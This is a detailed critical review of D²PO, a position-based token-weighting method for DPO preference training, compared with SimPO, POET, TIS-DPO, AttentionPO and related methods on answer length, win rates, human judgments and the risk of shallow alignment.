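### Did answers get shorter?

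Length bias was the original reason for the decay, but its effect on answer length depends on the model and the data. The figures below compare D²PO's and DPO's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts for the settings in the main results.

| Comparison | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral-NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, against DPO at β = 0.1 | −13% | +12% | −11% |
| On-policy, against DPO at β = 0.01 | −12% | 0% | −14% |
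| Off-policy, against DPO at β = 0.1 | +6% | +13% | +3% |

On-policy, D²PO made responses significantly shorter on Llama and Mistral but longer on Gemma, where they were almost exactly as long as DPO's at β = 0.01. Shao and colleagues' claim that D²PO produces significantly shorter responses on-policy therefore doesn't hold for Gemma.

The shorter answers are the best evidence that the decay has an effect that a smaller β does not. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 under plain DPO shortened Llama's answers by only 2% and lengthened Mistral's by 4%. D²PO roughly matched the raw win rates of the β = 0.01 runs on these two models with answers 12 to 14% shorter. Because the LC win rate adjusts for length, D²PO can lead on it while the raw win rate and Arena-Hard show no clear difference.

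In the off-policy runs, stronger decay went with longer answers. Llama's answers were 11% longer at γ = 0.95 than at 0.99, and Gemma's were 18% longer. Adjusting for length therefore removes much of D²PO's off-policy lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, reducing the gains from 6.1, 6.7 and 6.9 points to 2.8, 2.2 and 5.2. Plain DPO had not lengthened answers in these runs, so the decay had no length problem to correct.

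With Gemma, D²PO scored 67.2 on style-controlled Arena-Hard, which adjusts for features of presentation. DPO scored 57.2 at β = 0.1 and 66.4 at β = 0.01, and SimPO scored 66.3. Presentation does not account for D²PO's gain over DPO at β = 0.1, but the gain over DPO at β = 0.01 is only 0.8 points.

### SimPO and a larger model

On-policy, the reference-free version of D²PO beat SimPO on all three models, by 3.5, 2.3 and 7.4 points on LC win rate and by 4.2, 0.7 and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. It also did about as well as D²PO with a reference model, which supports leaving the reference model out for on-policy data. However, SimPO may not have been well tuned. Shao and colleagues give one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for all models. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adopts settings from SimPO's developers, with learning rates of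 8 × 10⁻⁷ for Gemma and 10⁻⁶ for Llama.

In off-policy training on Llama, SimPO collapsed to an LC win rate of 0.8%, and its average answer was less than 2% as long as the starting model's. On Gemma and Mistral it trained normally and came within about a point of D²PO on LC win rate, but on Arena-Hard it trailed by 18.6 points on Gemma and 5.2 on Mistral. D²PO with a reference model did not collapse, but the off-policy results do not include the reference-free version, which would share SimPO's weakness.

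Shao and colleagues made one on-policy comparison on a larger model, Gemma 2 27B. SimPO had the highest LC win rate at 61.3, followed by D²PO at 60.5 and DPO with β = 0.01 at 59.1. On Arena-Hard, D²PO scored 79.8, the same DPO run 78.6 and SimPO 75.3. DPO with β = 0.1 scored lowest on both, at 53.7 and 71.2. As with the smaller models, lowering β to 0.01 closes most of the gap between that run and D²PO.

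### Human judgments and general ability

Four people compared answers from the D²PO and DPO versions of Gemma 2 9B, in random order, for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Each judged answers to 50 prompts from each benchmark.

| Prompts from | D²PO wins | Ties | D²PO losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 116 | 36 | 48 |
| Arena-Hard | 107 | 62 | 31 |

Human judges preferred D²PO to DPO 67% of the time on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard, counting a tie as half a win. (The paper swaps these two percentages.) The margins are too wide to be chance, and they show that the gain does not depend on using GPT-4 as the judge. But Shao and colleagues do not specify the DPO model's β. If it was 0.1, as in their main results, the human judgments confirm a gain that DPO might also get from a smaller β. In that case, D²PO's answers were also 12% longer on AlpacaEval 2, which may have helped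 them on completeness. For example, in one of the paper's two sample comparisons, the models were asked for the world's largest ocean. The DPO model named the Pacific in one sentence, while the D²PO model added its area, volume and depth, which Shao and colleagues count in D²PO's favor.

Preference training often damages abilities that it does not target, so they also ran eight standard tests on Llama and Gemma. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 78.5 to 72.0 after D²PO, even though the abstract states that the method does not compromise general capabilities. The score fell more with DPO and SimPO, to 70.5 and 57.5. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama's score went from 61.7 to 61.4 with D²PO and to 56.7 with DPO. Gemma lost almost nothing on either test under any of the methods, and D²PO raised its score on MATH, a harder set of problems, from 19.4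 to 21.2.

These results are some evidence against explaining D²PO's gains by β alone. A smaller β lets a model drift further from its reference model, which Dutulescu and colleagues found hurts plain DPO on tasks like these. Yet D²PO, with its smaller effective β, preserved more ability than DPO. One possible reason is that the decay gives the later tokens of long responses almost no weight, so training on them overwrites less of what the model had already learned.

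### An outside test

Xiao and colleagues tested D²PO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. They used the original, off-policy UltraFeedback pairs for training and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge on AlpacaEval 2. They also compared SamPO and their own method, POET, which cuts both responses in a pair to the length of the shorter one.

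| Method | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9 | 10.6 | 1,569 |
| DPO + D²PO | 15.1 | 14.8 | 1,925 |
| DPO + SamPO | 22.4 | 15.6 | 1,319 |
| DPO + POET | 24.7 | 17.7 | 1,401 |
| SimPO | 20.0 | 18.0 | 1,777 |
| SimPO + D²PO | 12.5 | 7.9 | 1,127 |
| SimPO + SamPO | 19.6 | 17.6 | 1,789 |
| SimPO + POET | 24.2 | 23.7 | 1,939 |

DPO already used β = 0.01 here, and D²PO raised the LC win rate by another 2.2 points, similar to its advantage over DPO with the same β in the on-policy runs. D²PO also lengthened answers by 23%, in line with the off-policy results of Shao and colleagues. SamPO did far better than D²PO, although Shao and colleagues had found it weaker on nearly every score. SamPO's weights ignore position, so on this model evening out the token counts helped much more than favoring early tokens.

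The test may have put D²PO at a disadvantage. Xiao and colleagues used γ = 0.98, which they call the recommended value, but do not state D²PO's β or where the decay started. If they kept DPO's β of 0.01, the effective β was a tenth of the value used in the original experiments. POET's lead also comes from a comparison that its developers ran on a single model.

Adding D²PO to SimPO cut the LC win rate from 20.0 to 12.5. One possible cause is that this run was off-policy, whereas Shao and colleagues had restricted their reference-free loss to on-policy data. Another is how the two methods were combined. If the loss still divides by response length after the decay, the token weights add up to 0.125 for a 400-token response and 0.25 for a 200-token one. Because log-probabilities are negative, the longer response would score higher for its length alone. Pairs with a shorter chosen response would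 then have larger losses and dominate training, which would fit the 37% drop in answer length.

Huang and colleagues discuss D²PO as a method that relies on position instead of content, but they leave it out of their comparison with twelve other methods. Including it could have provided a second outside test.

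## Is position a good guide to which tokens matter?

D²PO's weights depend only on a token's position in the response, so the method assumes that early tokens matter more for quality. Shao and colleagues support this assumption with two observations. First, they compared three chat models with the same models after ordinary DPO training. The KL divergence between the two versions' predictions was largest at the first positions and shrank after that. Second, in 1,000 samples, the probability that a model assigns to each token of a response rose with position, up to about 0.9. They infer that later tokens leave little room for improvement, so training should concentrate on the early ones.

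Neither observation shows that early tokens need more weight than DPO already gives them. The KL plot comes from models trained with uniform weights, which evidently let DPO change the early predictions most. One could even conclude the opposite, that DPO gives later tokens too little weight.

DPO already gives smaller gradients to tokens the model is confident about. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. For a token with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's own logit is 1 − p. At equal weights, DPO's gradient on a token's own logit is therefore five times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.9, and D²PO's decay discounts confident late tokens a second time. An average probability near 0.9 can still include a few late tokens that are uncertain and decisive, such as a name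 or a date.

*Se-DPO* reports that token rewards fluctuate more during training where the reference model is less certain, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Its analysis supports weighting each token in proportion to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of the noise. Xiao and colleagues found that models are least certain at the start of a response, so under this rule early tokens should get extra weight only if their true rewards are large enough to offset the noise.

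Xiao and colleagues also make a better argument for giving early tokens extra weight. A model conditions each token on all the earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. One early token gets a bigger push than one late token, but a long response has so many late tokens that they dominate the sum. Both points are plausible, but neither establishes how steep the decay should be.

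### Training on only the start of a response

If the early tokens carry most of the preference signal, a model should learn nearly as much from responses with the end cut off. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu et al., 2025) tested this by keeping only the first part of every chosen and rejected response, then using the shortened responses to train reward models built on Gemma 2B and to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench (how often they score the better of two responses higher) and the DPO models' LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

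| Training data | Full | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| Reward model, RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| Reward model, SHP (human-written) | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |
| DPO, Skywork | 24.90 | 25.19 | 24.85 | 23.51 | 21.13 |

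The first half of a response matched or beat the full response in four of the five rows and came close in the fifth. People wrote the SHP responses, so the pattern doesn't come only from how language models write.

But on UltraFeedback, the source of D²PO's training prompts, accuracy fell with every cut. The totals also combine large gains and losses. On Skywork, keeping 40% of each response raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 70% to 81% but lowered it on ordinary chat from 81% to 70%, and chat is closer to what AlpacaEval 2 measures. The six-point gain on RLHFlow comes almost entirely from reasoning pairs, where accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. With changes this large, a difference of a point or two in the total means little.

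The DPO row is the most relevant to D²PO. The starting model's LC win rate was 21.45, so training on full responses added about 3.5 points, training on the first half added slightly more, and training on the first quarter added nothing. Cutting responses also reduces the total weight, which resembles lowering β, so these results don't isolate the effect of position. For a 400-token response with γ at 0.98, D²PO puts 87% of its weight on the first quarter and 12% on the second. The truncation results suggest that the second quarter should get more. At γ = 0.99, the first quarter's share is 65%. The comparison is rough because Qi and colleagues cut each response at a percentage of its length, while D²PO's weights depend on the number of tokens from the start.

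Qi and colleagues also tested this more directly during generation. They let a DPO-trained Llama 3 model write the first t tokens of an answer and had its starting checkpoint write the rest. They scored the answers with a reward model and measured how far the combined system drifted from the starting checkpoint. At the same drift, switching models partway through earned more reward than blending the two models' predictions at every token.

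That is good evidence that DPO's useful changes are mostly in early tokens. But a second scheme that ignores position also beat the blend. It uses the DPO model wherever the two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Position may therefore be mainly a proxy for where the models disagree.

### Early tokens or equal lengths?

To measure how much the opening of a response affects its quality, Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses from UltraFeedback, cut both responses after k tokens, and had two models write several completions of each prefix. The reward model ArmoRM then scored the completions. The gap in scores between completions of chosen and rejected prefixes appeared very early, grew with k, and then leveled off. So on average, the first part of a response determines most of the difference in quality.

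Their training method, POET, cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one and then applies DPO or SimPO unchanged, with no setting to tune. They prove that comparing prefixes of equal length leads to the same best policy as comparing whole responses, as long as the comparison also counts the expected value of what follows each prefix. POET leaves that value out because nobody can compute it. This is reasonable when the expected value after the cut is similar for both prefixes, which the leveling-off suggests is true of long prefixes.

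Truncating the longer response may remove what made it better or worse. To estimate how often this happens, Xiao and colleagues completed the truncated response and compared it with the intact shorter one. The original ranking held in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. In three runs with SimPO on Llama 3 8B, POET lowered the LC win rate by 2.8 points where the ranking held in 93.8% of pairs, and raised it by 2.0 and 2.9 points where it held in 98.5% and 98.9%. But POET's largest gain, 11.8 points over DPO, was for a Mistral 7B model trained on UltraFeedback, where the ranking held least often. Xiao and colleagues point out that the model writing the completions was a poor match for that dataset, so 91.4% may be an underestimate.

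Two sets of runs on the same Mistral model separated the effect of keeping early tokens from the effect of equal lengths. One set kept an initial share of each response's tokens. The other first cut both responses to the length of the shorter one, then kept an initial share of the remaining tokens. The table gives length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method and starting length | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept | 100% kept |
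|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, own length | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| DPO, shorter length | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| SimPO, own length | 12.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| SimPO, shorter length | 19.9 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

Keeping only the first half of each response improved DPO by 4.3 points, while equalizing response lengths improved it by 11.8. For SimPO, keeping early tokens without equalizing lengths made the results worse. Once the lengths were equal, DPO needed only the first quarter of the tokens to get most of the gain. So the early tokens carried enough signal here, but DPO could not use it well while the lengths differed.

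The comparison between POET and SamPO comes closest to isolating position. Both methods even out the token counts, but SamPO samples tokens at random while POET takes the first ones. With DPO, POET's LC win rate was 2.3 points higher than SamPO's. If the other settings were the same, the difference came from choosing early tokens, but it is small for a single pair of runs.

These results also make D²PO's low score in the same study harder to explain. For long responses, its weights favor early tokens and sum to nearly the same total for each response, much like POET's when it keeps 25%, yet that POET run scored 8.4 points higher. The gap probably comes from something else in the D²PO run's setup, such as a very low effective β.

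Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that truncating responses is unsuitable when the end determines which one is better, as when two solutions to a math problem differ only in the final answer. D²PO has the same limitation. With γ at 0.98, a wrong answer at position 300 has a weight of 0.002, so the error would barely affect the loss.

### The risk of shallow alignment

Despite their results, Qi and colleagues do not recommend training on truncated responses. They warn that it may improve scores while moving models further from what people want, because it aligns only the opening of an answer. They did not test this directly. AlpacaEval judges whole answers, which gives some protection against rewarding a good opening with a poor continuation, but their evaluation does not separately measure quality late in the response.

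*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, another ICLR 2025 paper, treats the same concentration as a defect. It found that safety training mostly changes a model's first few output tokens, which makes the resulting safety fragile, and it argues for training that also changes later tokens. On this view, the KL plot that motivated D²PO shows a problem that a decaying weight could make worse.

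Focusing on the opening also appears to help on ordinary safety tests. Xiao and colleagues trained models on pairs in which the safer response was the chosen one, then used a classifier to check the models' answers to 500 harmful requests. POET raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% on Mistral 7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% on Llama 3 8B. They attribute this to models usually refusing or complying in their first words. But a high refusal rate doesn't rule out shallow alignment, since the test doesn't check whether the later parts of an answer have become safer.

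Xiao and colleagues did not include D²PO in this test, and Shao and colleagues' main benchmarks cover helpfulness and general ability, so these results don't show whether D²PO makes safety training shallower than DPO does. A first check would be to train a model with each method on safety data and compare how much each changes the model's predictions late in a response.

### Reading importance from the content

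Other methods estimate the importance of each token from what it says. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, start from the idea that uniform weights would be right if every token in a response had the same expected reward. Real data is not like that, so they weight tokens to compensate. They first build two contrasting models, π⁺, which leans toward good responses, and π⁻, which leans toward bad ones. The ratio of the probabilities that the two models give a token then serves as an estimate of its reward:

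weight = exp( μ · clamp( log [π⁺(yₜ | …) / π⁻(yₜ | …)], −0.5, 1.5 ) )

The clamp keeps the logarithm between −0.5 and 1.5 so that no single token dominates. μ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. A token typical of good responses therefore gets a weight of up to 4.5 in a chosen response, and a token typical of bad ones gets up to 1.6 in a rejected response.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to build the pair. The first needs no extra training and gives one model two opposite instructions, such as to be harmless or harmful. The second fine-tunes one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. The third runs DPO twice, once normally and once with the labels swapped. On Llama 2 7B with safety data, plain DPO produced safe answers 74.4% of the time, and the three versions of TIS-DPO reached 75.9%, 89.6% and 96.7%. The first version therefore added little,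 while the third did best but needs two extra DPO runs before the main training.

Liu and colleagues checked that the estimated weights matter by replacing them with random ones, and the share of safe answers fell to 21%. However, they describe the random weights as numbers between the clamp's two limits. If so, about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction. Setting every weight to 1 is the fairer comparison, and it gave 74.9% safe answers, about the same as DPO.

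AttentionPO, which Huang and colleagues published in May 2026, needs no extra model. It prompts the reference model to choose the better of the two responses by producing a single token, "A" or "B", and records the model's attention to each response token at that step. It repeats this with the responses in the other order, averages the two sets of values, and scales them so that the weights in each response add up to its length. This takes two extra forward passes per training pair.

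On Llama 3 8B Instruct, AttentionPO raised the LC win rate from DPO's 49.0 to 60.8 but scored slightly lower than DPO on Arena-Hard, 52.1 against 54.0. On a version of the model with only supervised fine-tuning, it scored much higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, 49.7 against 38.5, and slightly lower on LC win rate. Swapping weights between models provides the best evidence that how the weight is distributed among tokens matters. When Huang and colleagues trained the Instruct model with attention from the weaker model, its LC win rate was 48.5, no better than DPO's. The total weight was unchanged, so it can't explain the difference.

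Huang and colleagues call position-based weights like D²PO's "rigid", and after inspecting their data by hand they concluded that opening tokens are usually unimportant starting phrases. This is weak evidence against D²PO. Models tend to pay a lot of attention to the very first token whatever it is, and AttentionPO corrects for that by resetting this one token to the average weight. Without the correction, the LC win rate was 61.1 instead of 60.8 and the raw win rate 57.3 instead of 58.3. D²PO's case rests on the first hundred or so tokens, and one token says little about those. Many of the tokens with the highest average weights were words like "Yes", "No" and "True", which often come at the start of an answer. (Short answers inflate this list, since the averages come from weights that add up to 1 in each response.)

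The content-based methods also differ in which tokens they treat as important. OTPO (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*) matches tokens in the chosen response with tokens in the rejected one that have similar internal representations. It gives more weight to tokens with a close match, on the theory that the parts two responses share are the most relevant to the question. TIS-DPO instead emphasizes tokens that distinguish good responses from bad ones. OTPO improved the LC win rate by 2.6 to 10.9% over DPO, but it also gives both responses the same total weight, so part of the gain may come from removing length bias.

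TDPO, an earlier method, adds a term to the DPO loss based on the token-by-token KL divergence from the reference model, but it does not estimate which tokens matter. TIS-DPO includes a weighted version of this term, and removing it lowered the share of safe answers only from 96.7% to 95.3%.

*Se-DPO*, from August 2026, raises a problem for every fixed weighting, whether by position or by content. Of the tokens whose learned weights were in the top fifth at the start of training, only 33.6% were still in the top fifth at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance. On Llama 3 8B, updating the weights throughout training raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.8 to 50.6, while freezing them after a short warm-up raised it to only 41.2. But the frozen weights came from an early, noisy estimate, so their poor result doesn't show that a fixed decay would do as badly. Updating the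 weights also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.2 to 6.9.

D²PO needs far less compute than most of these methods. It requires no second training run, extra forward pass or matching step, because it only applies fixed weights to token rewards that DPO already computes. It also adds no estimation noise. But its weights can reflect only the average importance of each position, so they will be wrong for any response whose decisive part comes late. The AttentionPO results don't include a D²PO run, so they can't show whether the extra passes improve on a simple decay. Plotting the average TIS-DPO or AttentionPO weight against position would easily show how much the two approaches overlap.
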